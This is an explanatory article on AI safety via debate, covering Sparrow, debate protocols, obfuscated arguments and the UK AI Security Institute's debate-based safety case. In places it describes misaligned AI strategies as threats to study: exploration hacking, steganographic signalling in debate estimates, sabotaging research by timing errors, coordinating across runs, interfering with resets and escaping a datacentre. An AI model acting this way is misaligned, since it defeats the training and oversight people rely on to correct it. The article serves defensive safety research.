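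The team's largest project in this line was a chatbot called Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). The researchers built it from Chinchilla, a smaller but stronger successor to Gopher, and wrote 23 rules for it, such as not to make threats, give financial advice or claim to have feelings. In some conversations, raters chose the best of several possible replies; in others, they saw one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it. The researchers trained separate models to predict preferences and rule-breaking, then used both to train Sparrow. As with GopherCite, raters could see evidence from the web next to factual answers.

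When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. When people tried to make it break its rules, it did so in 8% of conversations.

Glaese and colleagues wrote that they chose dialogue for Sparrow partly to gain experience and build infrastructure for using dialogue to supervise AI. As an example, they described a discussion they had on Slack about one of Sparrow's replies. A user had asked Sparrow to help find a boyfriend, ideally someone kind and caring like Sparrow, and it had answered that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher complained that Sparrow was assuming the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it had made no such assumption, and that the user had asked for a boyfriend. A third noticed that the reply left it unclear whether Sparrow itself had a gender. The first researcher had misread a very short conversation,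 and the second had missed the remaining flaw in the reply. Capable models might supply such corrections, and the researchers described debate as the adversarial form of this kind of discussion. They thought supervision would also need a cooperative form, in which people and models work out together what they mean.

Sparrow behaved well on factual questions but wrote racist poems, which made Irving wary of trusting good behaviour to carry over to new situations. He told 80,000 Hours that developers who put a model into a very different domain generally have to change the data or the training method. The poems illustrate why the 2022 plan included red teaming.

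### Steps towards debate, or a different subject?

Irving's team may have spent these years patiently building the parts that debate needs. A less charitable reading is that DeepMind was interested in chatbots, and the team's work turned into making them polite and accurate.

An online bibliography titled *Geoffrey Irving* lists 14 papers from his time at DeepMind, and ML Anthology's *Irving, Geoffrey* adds one more, about language models that look up text in a large database. The count here is rough because some of the 15 papers could go in more than one row.

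| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Debate itself | 1 |
| Work that the researchers linked to debate (quotations, red teaming, uncertainty, Sparrow) | 4 |
| Risks and harms of language models | 4 |
| Building language models or making them faster | 3 |
| Other training methods and interpretability | 3 |

Debate was less neglected than a share of one in 15 suggests. Irving was one of many co-authors on several of these papers, so they are weak evidence of how he spent his time. He also told Filan that the team had done, but not shared, "bits and pieces" of work on longer debates.

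The researchers described the plan to return to debate in the GopherCite paper, the hiring post and the Sparrow paper while the work was going on, which is good evidence that Irving didn't invent it afterwards to connect unrelated projects. The focus on language came from OpenAI. Irving said that he, Christiano and Amodei had turned to language models there because their safety methods involved people and machines talking through problems. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Irving described Sparrow as a research model that wasn't ready for release.

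If debate means any system in which models criticise themselves, it's easy to call something a step towards it. What the team did next is a better test. After GopherCite, it planned to use several quotations and then add an opponent. Sparrow still used one piece of evidence at a time and had no opponent. The team had even removed GopherCite's ability to choose a passage from a longer page, because Sparrow needed the space for the conversation and its instructions. Sparrow added rules, longer conversations and better behaviour under provocation, which are useful in a chatbot but did little to bring debate closer.

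Most of the work on Sparrow's rules also avoided the problem that debate is supposed to solve, which is how a weaker judge can get trustworthy answers from a system that knows more. Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that their methods only dealt with harms that raters could detect "without significant help". They described their work as covering width, meaning many different rules, and left depth for later, including using debate to catch violations that raters would miss. GopherCite addressed part of the problem by giving raters evidence they didn't have.

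DeepMind's descriptions of the team show why the two readings are hard to separate. Its 2022 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, gave researchers "dual goals" of using communication as a tool for safety and reducing the harm that language models cause. Debate belongs mainly to the first goal and Sparrow's rules mainly to the second. DeepMind emphasised the second when it introduced Sparrow to the public in *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), describing a chatbot that would be more "helpful, correct, and harmless". Irving also accepted, when Filan raised it, that methods for getting more out of weak human feedback make AI systems more capable as well as safer. A company has reasons to fund such work even if it never intends to run a debate.

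The debate agenda was diluted, though probably not abandoned. DeepMind gave Irving far more people and computing power than the OpenAI debate team seems to have had, and the Sparrow paper alone has 34 authors. Most of the team's work went into parts of the debate agenda that were also useful for ordinary chatbots. Nothing in the publication record shows that managers pushed the team in this direction, and the researchers may have found that these parts took longer than they expected.

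The one paper on debate itself, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, came out on 27 November 2023, shortly before Irving left. In it, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all at Google DeepMind, returned to complexity theory and designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only limited computation.

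## How far has theory dealt with false arguments that nobody can refute?

When Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, debate theory had no solution for them. Theorists have since designed several protocols that keep a dishonest debater from benefiting from a flaw that neither debater can find. Under each protocol, however, some true arguments can no longer win or take a great deal of work to make.

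### Doubly-efficient debate

The honest debater in the 2018 theorem may need enormous computing power. To play Bob's part in the prime-counting game for numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, it would have to count the primes in ranges too large for any computer.

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set a stricter goal. The honest debater should win without doing much more computation than it would take to answer the question directly, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge should need only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the task. Their example is training a model to write contracts. Misplaced commas in contracts and laws have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters, but no developer can pay lawyers to read every draft a model produces in training.

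The simplest version has two debaters and a judge. The task is a set of instructions that a patient person could follow, some of which require human judgement.

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step.
2. Bob either accepts her work or points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if necessary.

If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T × log T.

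People can answer the same question differently, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and plans to collect studies, throw out those with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Alice throws out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study. Alice wins if about 75% of them call it flawed, and Bob wins if the share is far from 75%.

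This version also stops a dishonest Alice from choosing the random events in a long simulation to suit herself, a problem the 2018 paper left open. At each random step, Alice asks an isolated copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks an isolated copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to decide what happens next. Neither debater can control the result as long as the other's number is really random.

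The guarantee for this version requires that small errors in predicting human judgement don't add up to a large error in the final answer. K measures how far these errors can add up, and the number of human judgements needed grows with K². If K stays small, the judge's work hardly depends on the length of the task, T, but once K reaches about the square root of T, the protocol saves the judge no work.

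Obfuscated arguments fail here because Alice has to write out her whole argument, breaking down any obscure step until people could judge each part directly. Bob can predict those judgements, so he checks each of the 100 steps in her bridge argument and finds the false one.

That requirement is demanding. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that in software, the programmer would have to document why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. This gives up the main attraction of debate, which is going straight to the disputed part, and it can't help when no written argument of manageable length exists.

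### Why debate results have to relativise

Complexity theorists already knew how to check a powerful machine's work without an opponent. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted machine can convince a fast checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem by responding to random questions. If this worked for AI oversight, there would be little need for a second debater.

The method behind IP = PSPACE doesn't work for human judgement because the checker needs an exact mathematical definition of a correct answer, such as the code of a program that tests solutions. Nobody has that code. Researchers can only ask a person a question and note the answer, which theorists call querying a black box, or *oracle*. A result *relativises* if it still holds when everyone involved can query the same oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, and it is false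 with some oracles.

Their own protocol does relativise. It ends in a dispute over a single step, and the judge can ask a person if that step requires human judgement. The protocol relies on competition between the debaters instead of mathematical structure, which human judgement lacks. In a 2025 post, *The need to relativise in debate*, Irving and Simon Marshall argued that debate results must relativise. The post is part of a series on debate that Hilton put together in *UK AISI Alignment Team* (2025).

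The condition is useful for sorting proposals, because a proof about what debate can verify has little bearing on human oversight if it depends on reading the judge's code.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol again breaks claims into parts, but the debaters have different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find a flaw, and Alice has to show that he is wrong.

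1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small opening payment, which is likelier the more Bob agrees with her.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The judge's rules work out what those probabilities imply for the claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
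5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the verdict is compared with Bob's probability.

The false bridge argument has 99 true steps and one false step that neither debater can identify. Bob is confident that the bridge is unsafe, so he gives its safety a probability near zero. When Alice lists her 100 steps, he gives each one a 99% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. He needs the second claim because treating the steps as independent would imply a 37% chance that all of them hold, which contradicts his near-zero figure. The protocol therefore lets him assign a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.

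Alice now has to pick a step and say whether Bob's 99% is too high or too low. If she says it's too low, then in 99 cases out of 100 the step is true and she gains 1 point, the difference between 99% and 100%. In the remaining case the step is false and she loses 99 points, so on average she gains nothing. Saying that 99% is too high doesn't help her either, since she then loses 1 point 99 times and gains 99 points once. Bob therefore no longer has to find the false step, because Alice has to know something he doesn't to gain on average.

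Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this against any dishonest strategy. Their proof starts with a Bob who knows nothing. Whenever a test built from Alice's abilities can tell his probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities slightly. They show that a limited number of adjustments is enough, so the finished Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice.

Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It shows that a good Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The bound on Bob's size also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so it is impractical for Alice to present 100 steps at once. She would have to split them into halves, then quarters, and so on for seven rounds. Bob can spread his doubt over the halves in the same way, and Alice still gains nothing on average.

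### The conditions for an honest prover to win

A protocol that rejected everything would also defeat liars. It is only useful if an honest Alice can win as well.

Suppose Alice is right and Bob lies about the main claim. He can keep lying until a person contradicts him in the last round, or he can start telling the truth earlier, which makes his probabilities inconsistent. Alice gains either way, and because the stakes rise every round, this gain outweighs any earlier losses. But the argument only works if Bob can't get back to the truth through many tiny inconsistencies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a condition called *stability*.

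Stability, measured by a number ρ (rho), limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the main claim. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most 1 percentage point, his probability for the main claim is off by at most ρ points.

Suppose Alice claims that most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. The result would reverse only if a quarter of the supporting studies were wrong. So to deny the claim, Bob has to mark down the supporting studies by 25 points on average, and Alice can easily catch an error that big. In this example, ρ is 4.

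A true bridge argument with 100 steps is much less stable. Bob can falsely say that the bridge will fall, give each step a 99% chance of being true, and add that exactly one is false. Alice knows that every step is true, but whichever she picks, she gains only 1 point for exposing an error of 100 points about the bridge, so ρ is 100. Training would need on the order of 100 debates to distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one, which is no better than having people check every step.

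So the protocol can't distinguish a true chain of this kind from a false one, and if developers set a low limit on ρ, it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. They also argue that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on a long list of imprecise human judgements all being right. That seems reasonable for a claim about a drug, but less so for mathematics, where every step of a proof must hold. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest that debaters write proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify.

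Alice needs only one stable argument for an answer, even if all her other arguments for it are unstable. In code review, she might not be able to prove line by line that a program is correct, but she could supply enough tests to show that it probably works, even if Bob doubts each test a little.

The main theorem in the original 2025 version was wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three university researchers, found the error and repaired the theorem by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. They became co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

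In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post introducing the original version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) also reported a proof, using the earlier definition, that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. In practice, however, a judge who sees three pieces of evidence may not be able to tell whether they are independent.

The honest prover must also be able to correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. This excludes answers that a model reaches by something like intuition and can't break down into parts it knows to be true. Irving explained in the comments on the post that, without this condition, a mathematical trick could turn any argument into one with plenty of independent evidence, but the evidence would consist of claims the prover couldn't evaluate.

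The last condition is that Bob has access to the same heuristics (knowledge and rules of thumb) as Alice. Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the bridge example, she could lie about the bridge, pick the false step, say Bob's 99% is too high and collect 99 points. Irving replied that the two debaters are supposed to be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or thoughts. If Alice is a much stronger model, the guarantee no longer holds.

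Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if all these conditions hold, Alice answers nearly every question correctly in a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where she commits to a strategy first and Bob chooses his best reply. This suggests training Bob several times for every update to Alice. Developers could also tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked, but because the guarantee covers only averages, her payoff in a single debate doesn't reliably show whether she was right.

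### Did this solve the problem?

Barnes, who first came across the problem, praised the mathematics in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the difficulty had always been telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, since a judge can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every suspicious argument. The new protocol didn't solve the examples in her 2020 post, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. The 2026 revision kept the title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

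Irving agreed with her. Jacob Pfau, his colleague at the AI Security Institute, was less sure. He thought it should be significant news to most people who knew about obfuscated arguments that these arguments threaten only a protocol's ability to accept true answers.

Pfau has a point, because a training method that rewards lying is worse than one that sometimes fails to reward the truth. But Barnes's objection matters more to whether anyone will use debate. If most of what advanced AI systems know depends on long, delicate arguments, people won't be able to supervise much with a protocol that rejects such arguments.

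Barnes saw two ways around the problem. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they're hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. Otherwise, theorists would need a protocol for telling whether the debaters would know where an argument's flaw was if it had one, and nobody has designed such a protocol.

### How much checking is unavoidable

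Several papers from 2026 calculate how much checking debate requires. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. The paper again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice writes out an entire calculation, and Bob gives the address of one wrong step. The judge reads the address, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation with 100 simple steps, that is 10 bits, 7 for the address and 3 for the result and inputs.

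They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, this is around 20 bits if the judge's own calculation is short, which is close to the minimum. If the calculation's length grows with the square of the question's length, the judge needs about 43 bits. The result is encouraging about how much human time debate would take, but it assumes that Bob can find the error, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments.

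The situation is very different if Bob can't find the error. Three of the researchers who corrected prover-estimator debate worked with Brown-Cohen to design a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026).

1. Alice answers the question, splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once.
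3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument, and they repeat the process on that subclaim.
4. A person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

Suppose Alice argues that most of the literature supports a statistical assumption because 66 out of 99 papers do. If most of it doesn't, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be wrong or misdescribed, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a bad one if he picks one of the 66 at random. If Alice instead says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single bad paper would reverse the result, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

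Repeating a debate can take far less work than checking every final claim. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, three levels produce nearly a million final claims. If ρ is 4 at each level, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a false answer, so about 300 repetitions catch it 99% of the time.

The guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. Honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, not only on average. Bob doesn't need to know what Alice knows, because he only has to understand how the argument fits together.

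The protocol doesn't help with the bridge argument, though. The table shows what happens to a false and a true version of that argument under each set of rules, assuming that nobody can tell where a false step is and that the limit on ρ in the last protocol is 4.

| Protocol | False 100-step argument | True 100-step argument |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with recursion | Alice nearly always wins | Alice wins |
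| Doubly-efficient debate | Alice has to spell out every step, and Bob then finds the flaw | Alice wins if she can spell out every step |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice gains nothing on average | Alice gains about 1 point in 100 |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Alice loses at once | Alice loses at once |

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. With d levels, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ human judgements, even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument. They call their protocol "instance optimal" because this holds for each question, not just the hardest ones.

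This result is sobering for debate because the original hope was that a clever opponent would find the flaw. The best possible protocol of this kind instead uses a well-designed random spot check as the opponent. To do better, theorists would have to give up the black-box assumption, perhaps by finding some structure in human judgement that a protocol can use. Li and colleagues also ask whether a protocol could make better use of a Bob who can solve the same problems as Alice.

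Some tasks may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which the Institute's Alignment Project supported, develops checks that use a single prover. According to Li and colleagues, these checks work if the final answer stays the same when a small share of the human judgements are wrong, or if the judgements have a certain algebraic structure. The first condition is a special case of stability, the kind of robustness that lets an honest debater win.

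### Winning honestly with another aim

All these guarantees are about whether the judge reaches the right answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, ask what else a winning debater can communicate. They are at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and worked with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Suppose a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame. It can win by choosing accurate evidence that also points to poor maintenance.

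They studied this in the probability version of doubly-efficient debate. Alice's estimates don't have to be exact, so she can shift each one slightly up or down to signal something unrelated to the question. Small enough shifts hardly affect her chance of winning. The information adds up over the debate, roughly in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of each shift's size, until the signal is complete.

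Holland and colleagues use framing to explain why this matters, but their theorem measures how much hidden information a transcript contains. It doesn't show that a human judge would notice that information or change their mind because of it. A debater who deliberately skews its estimates is honest only in the sense that each estimate falls within the permitted margin.

They also propose a defence in which Bob can object to a consistent tilt over many rounds as well as to a single bad estimate. Checking 100 rounds together can expose a tilt about ten times smaller than checking one round can. The judge has to do more work, and the defence covers only this kind of signalling.

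### What the proofs still assume

Training may not reach an honest equilibrium even when one has been proven to exist. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, updating the estimator five times as often as the prover, and had larger models judge the final claims. The debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour.

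Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way such models learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment is weak evidence for that. The model was tiny by current standards, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to make accurate predictions, whereas the theory requires training it to beat the prover. Still, the theory doesn't guarantee that ordinary training would succeed with a better model.

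There may also be a more basic problem with how debaters learn. Most debate theory assumes that they already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) instead has them learn the judge's standards from successive verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. The paper constructs cases in which two opposing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while two cooperating debaters do so after a fixed number of mistakes. These cases don't show that competition usually hurts learning, but they do show that it isn't always the best way to learn from a judge.

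The theory also gives little indication of how many real questions have stable arguments. Pfau suggested testing this by asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, without showing the judge the book. A dishonest debater could present a valid proof that isn't the one in the book, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence would look like in this case.

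The protocols can cope with people who disagree or make random mistakes, but not with people who all make the same mistake. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable. Alice, the debater who writes the subclaims, can word them to exploit this. Bob then has to either contradict the judges or give inconsistent probabilities, and he loses points either way.

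When debaters are still learning what the judge wants, even an occasional wrong verdict can lead to several wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems in which this can happen however well the debaters learn. In ordinary learning from corrected answers, the error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of bad corrections, but in these problems it may always stay higher.

Irving replied to the commenter that debate is a shortcut for a much larger process in which people would examine every branch of an argument. If people's biases would lead that process to a bad answer, a perfect debate will reach the same answer faster. He thought some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, and called this "a big issue" that needed more work. He was particularly concerned about using AI for safety research, because people love to believe that a new safety scheme might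 work.

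## Why did debate move into government, and what did the UK AI Security Institute do with it?

Irving went into government for reasons other than debate, and debate had no clear place in his work there at first. In 2025, a new team at the Institute used it as the main example in a plan to get many more researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

### Irving's reasons for leaving industry

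In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for the move. The first was that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI. He thought many approaches could work given enough time, but all of them still had important milestones to reach, and researchers had known about many of the problems for years. The second was that governments could help by making the risks public and coordinating decisions to reduce them.

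His second reason was that he expected to have more influence there. Every area of AI safety was short of people, but the shortage was worst in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the Institute was the better choice.

Irving had also become uncomfortable working in industry. Safety research at an AI company can speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer. He thought this was often a good trade, but living with it day to day made him uneasy. In a 2024 TIME profile by Perrigo, he added that economic pressure makes it hard for companies to put safety first even if they want to.

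The Institute focused on safety and offered him a role in diplomacy. He joined the British delegation to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Companies had also made non-binding promises to let the Institute test new models before release.

When Irving was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on, since other staff already covered testing. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He eventually spent most of his time on *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. His post about joining doesn't mention debate.

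Safety cases probably led him back to debate. The developer of a weak model can argue that it isn't capable of serious harm, and the developer of a stronger one can argue that monitoring and restrictions would contain it. Once neither argument works, the developer has to show that the model won't try to cause harm. Debate is one of the few training methods with a theory of why that might be true.

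By April 2025, the Institute had an Alignment Team, which *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) described as new. Its two jobs were to work towards alignment safety cases and to fund other people's alignment research. Irving wrote the team's debate safety case with Jacob Pfau (also at New York University), Marie Buhl (also at the Centre for the Governance of AI) and Benjamin Hilton. The debate protocol they had in mind came from a project led by Jonah Brown-Cohen, who was still at Google DeepMind, Irving's previous employer, so the government programme relied on continued work there.

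### Dividing up the problem

The team published its plan in May 2025 in *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda*. It has four steps:

1. Take a promising alignment method and sketch the safety case that a developer would have to make for it.
2. Find the claims in the sketch that nobody can yet support.
3. Turn those gaps into well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science.
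4. Find experts in those fields who don't work on alignment, and pay them to try.

The team thought that alignment researchers had trouble seeing which problems mattered most, because the value of one result often depends on several others. Researchers therefore tended to choose problems that were elegant or easy to make progress on. A safety case shows how the problems fit together, so people can work on them separately.

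One such piece is "eliciting bad contexts", which means finding the situations in which a model would misbehave. This gives researchers who study the inner workings of models a narrower goal than understanding everything in them. Debate theorists can assume that someone will solve this problem and design protocols on that basis.

The team started with honesty because many of the ways an AI system could do large-scale harm involve deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a proposed plan is dangerous. Honesty is also easier to define than most other things people want from AI.

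The team hoped to use *asymptotic guarantees* as evidence. These are proofs that a system will meet some standard if training has enough resources, such as time and good human judgements. Developers would also need evidence that real training gets close enough. Pfau presented this as a middle way between testing, which can't cover every situation, and proving that a particular model never does anything unsafe, which seems too hard.

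In a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving explained why he wanted more theory. AI companies mostly plan to rely on practical measures such as monitoring until AI systems can do safety research themselves. He said that this might work, but that the measures could all fail for the same reason, and that nobody should expect them to be more than about 99% reliable. Much of his own work, including debate, came from assuming that complexity theory's ideas about checking a more powerful computer's work would carry over to machine learning in some form.

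A commenter on the agenda didn't expect debate to succeed but was glad that the team's smaller problems would be useful anyway. The commenter was less happy with the item on systematic human error, arguing that nearly every error is systematic given a detailed enough model of people. The team proposed in reply a weaker assumption, that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. The protocol would then check whether errors on that share could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could.

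### The debate safety case

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues imagined an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman language model for its own AI research. They wanted to show that the model wouldn't sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

The company runs two copies of the model. The first, called the oracle, answers researchers' questions and helps them plan, but can't run code. The second, called the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question and let it work for, say, 12 hours, in which it does research that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. They don't ask it questions that call for value judgements.

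Buhl and colleagues chose this setting because it is plausibly *low-stakes*, meaning that a few bad decisions can do little damage. Debate training can at best make errors rare, so it isn't enough where a single error could be catastrophic. Their safety case covers only the agent. The oracle would need a similar safety case, with more attention to the risk that it manipulates or blackmails the researchers.

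The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The agent stays about as accurate while the company is using it.
4. In this setting, the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

The company trains the agent with prover-estimator debate. To support the first claim, that the agent plays the debate game well, it needs a proof that good players can exist without vast computing power. It also has to show that training has levelled off because the debaters have found their best strategies.

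The last part is the hardest because of *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. A debater might avoid a certain counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Its score would level off and training would look finished. One possible test is to stop training Alice, the prover, but keep training Bob, the estimator. If her score doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back.

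The advantage of this approach is that the company only has to show that the model isn't passing up rewards, and doesn't have to define scheming or look for it directly. But Buhl and colleagues don't know how to show that reliably, and they call their belief that exploration hacking is the main danger at this stage "mostly a hunch".

**Rewarding correct answers.** More exploration only helps if the game rewards correct answers. The company can't check this directly, because debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't verify. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which produces every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on each line of argument. M would take far too much computation to run. The company would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

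Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first part, because M would expose the flaw in a false argument but a real debater might not. Buhl and colleagues relied on the new protocol to prevent this, although its proof was still unpublished. The version published the following month contained the error that three university researchers later corrected. The protocol also requires stability, which means that small errors don't change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues left the box for evidence of stability blank.

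M could also be wrong. An experienced researcher may correctly sense that a project will fail but be unable to defend that view step by step. A false claim might survive if a debater uses the same word differently in different subclaims, similar to the trick in OpenAI's iceberg debate. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

M would inherit any biases that the human judges share. The company would also use a model to imitate the judges, and that model might misrepresent their views on purpose, perhaps to help the agent. Buhl and colleagues expected getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

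A model might behave well in training but differently once a company relies on it. The proposed solution is to keep training the model while it is in use. Debaters argue about each of its actions, for example whether it is the right next step, and the company regularly retrains the model on the results. For a stricter check on finished papers, the company trains a separate version of the model to assess them, holds several debates about each paper, and uses the paper only if it passes every time.

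The fourth claim is about surviving the agent's remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that each of these errors is as harmful as it could be. The company then has to show that sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent can manage in one run.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1 in 1,000 of them is bad, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions. If the errors are random and independent, there is practically no chance of 20 in the same run. But an agent that can choose when to err could behave perfectly in 19 runs and take 20 bad actions in the next, with the same average error rate. The team acknowledges this difficulty in its agenda, noting that learning theory usually treats errors as random, while the worst case for safety is a model that controls them.

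Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from coordinating between runs. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or coordinate without communicating because every run uses the same model. In the example above, the agent might not need to coordinate, because it could misbehave on one type of question that comes up in a twentieth of runs. An average error rate is therefore not enough to support this claim, and the company would also need some limit on how errors cluster.

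Buhl and colleagues don't think that anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. They list five areas for further work:

- better debate protocols, including ones that don't need stability or that tolerate shared human biases
- experiments on whether debate works in practice, since most earlier ones used short debates about the same collection of reading-comprehension questions
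- ways to detect and prevent exploration hacking
- high-stakes settings, where retraining after an error may be too late
- the link between answering questions honestly and acting well

They have two partial ideas for high-stakes settings. One is to have the model propose many actions and apply something like online training to them before it carries any out. The other is to extend the evidence for the first two claims. For example, a method for eliciting bad contexts might also help the company make training more like real use. They also think a low-stakes case could be valuable by itself, because a company might use an early system under careful conditions to work out how to align more dangerous ones.

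### Objections from safety engineers

Engineers have written safety cases since 1965, starting in Britain's nuclear industry. Google DeepMind has committed to producing them for AI models that cross certain capability thresholds. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York object that alignment researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. Two of the three work at the university's Institute for Safe Autonomy.

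Feakins and colleagues mainly object that alignment safety cases start too late. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they take the system out of service. Alignment safety cases mostly try to justify deploying a model that already exists. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because planes survive test flights. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a document that approves a decision already made.

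They also think researchers give too little attention to hazards. Safety engineers normally begin by listing what could go wrong, then reduce each risk and record what remains. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also describes starting with hazards and then arguing that the measures against each one are sufficient.

Feakins and colleagues' main examples are other AI safety cases, but some of their criticism also fits the one on debate. The complaint about timing fits only partly. Most of the evidence would come from training, and the company would keep checking the agent throughout its use. The complaint about hazards fits better. Buhl and colleagues started with a training method and chose a setting in which it might be enough. They name three dangers from the agent (sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the datacentre)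 but work through only the first.

The Institute doesn't appear to have published a reply. It could argue that Buhl and colleagues were looking for research problems, not seeking approval for a system. That is a good defence of their sketch, but it wouldn't help a company that used a similar document to justify deployment.

### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, the Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund to pay for the outside research. It started with over £15 million. Its backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that researchers could also get a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

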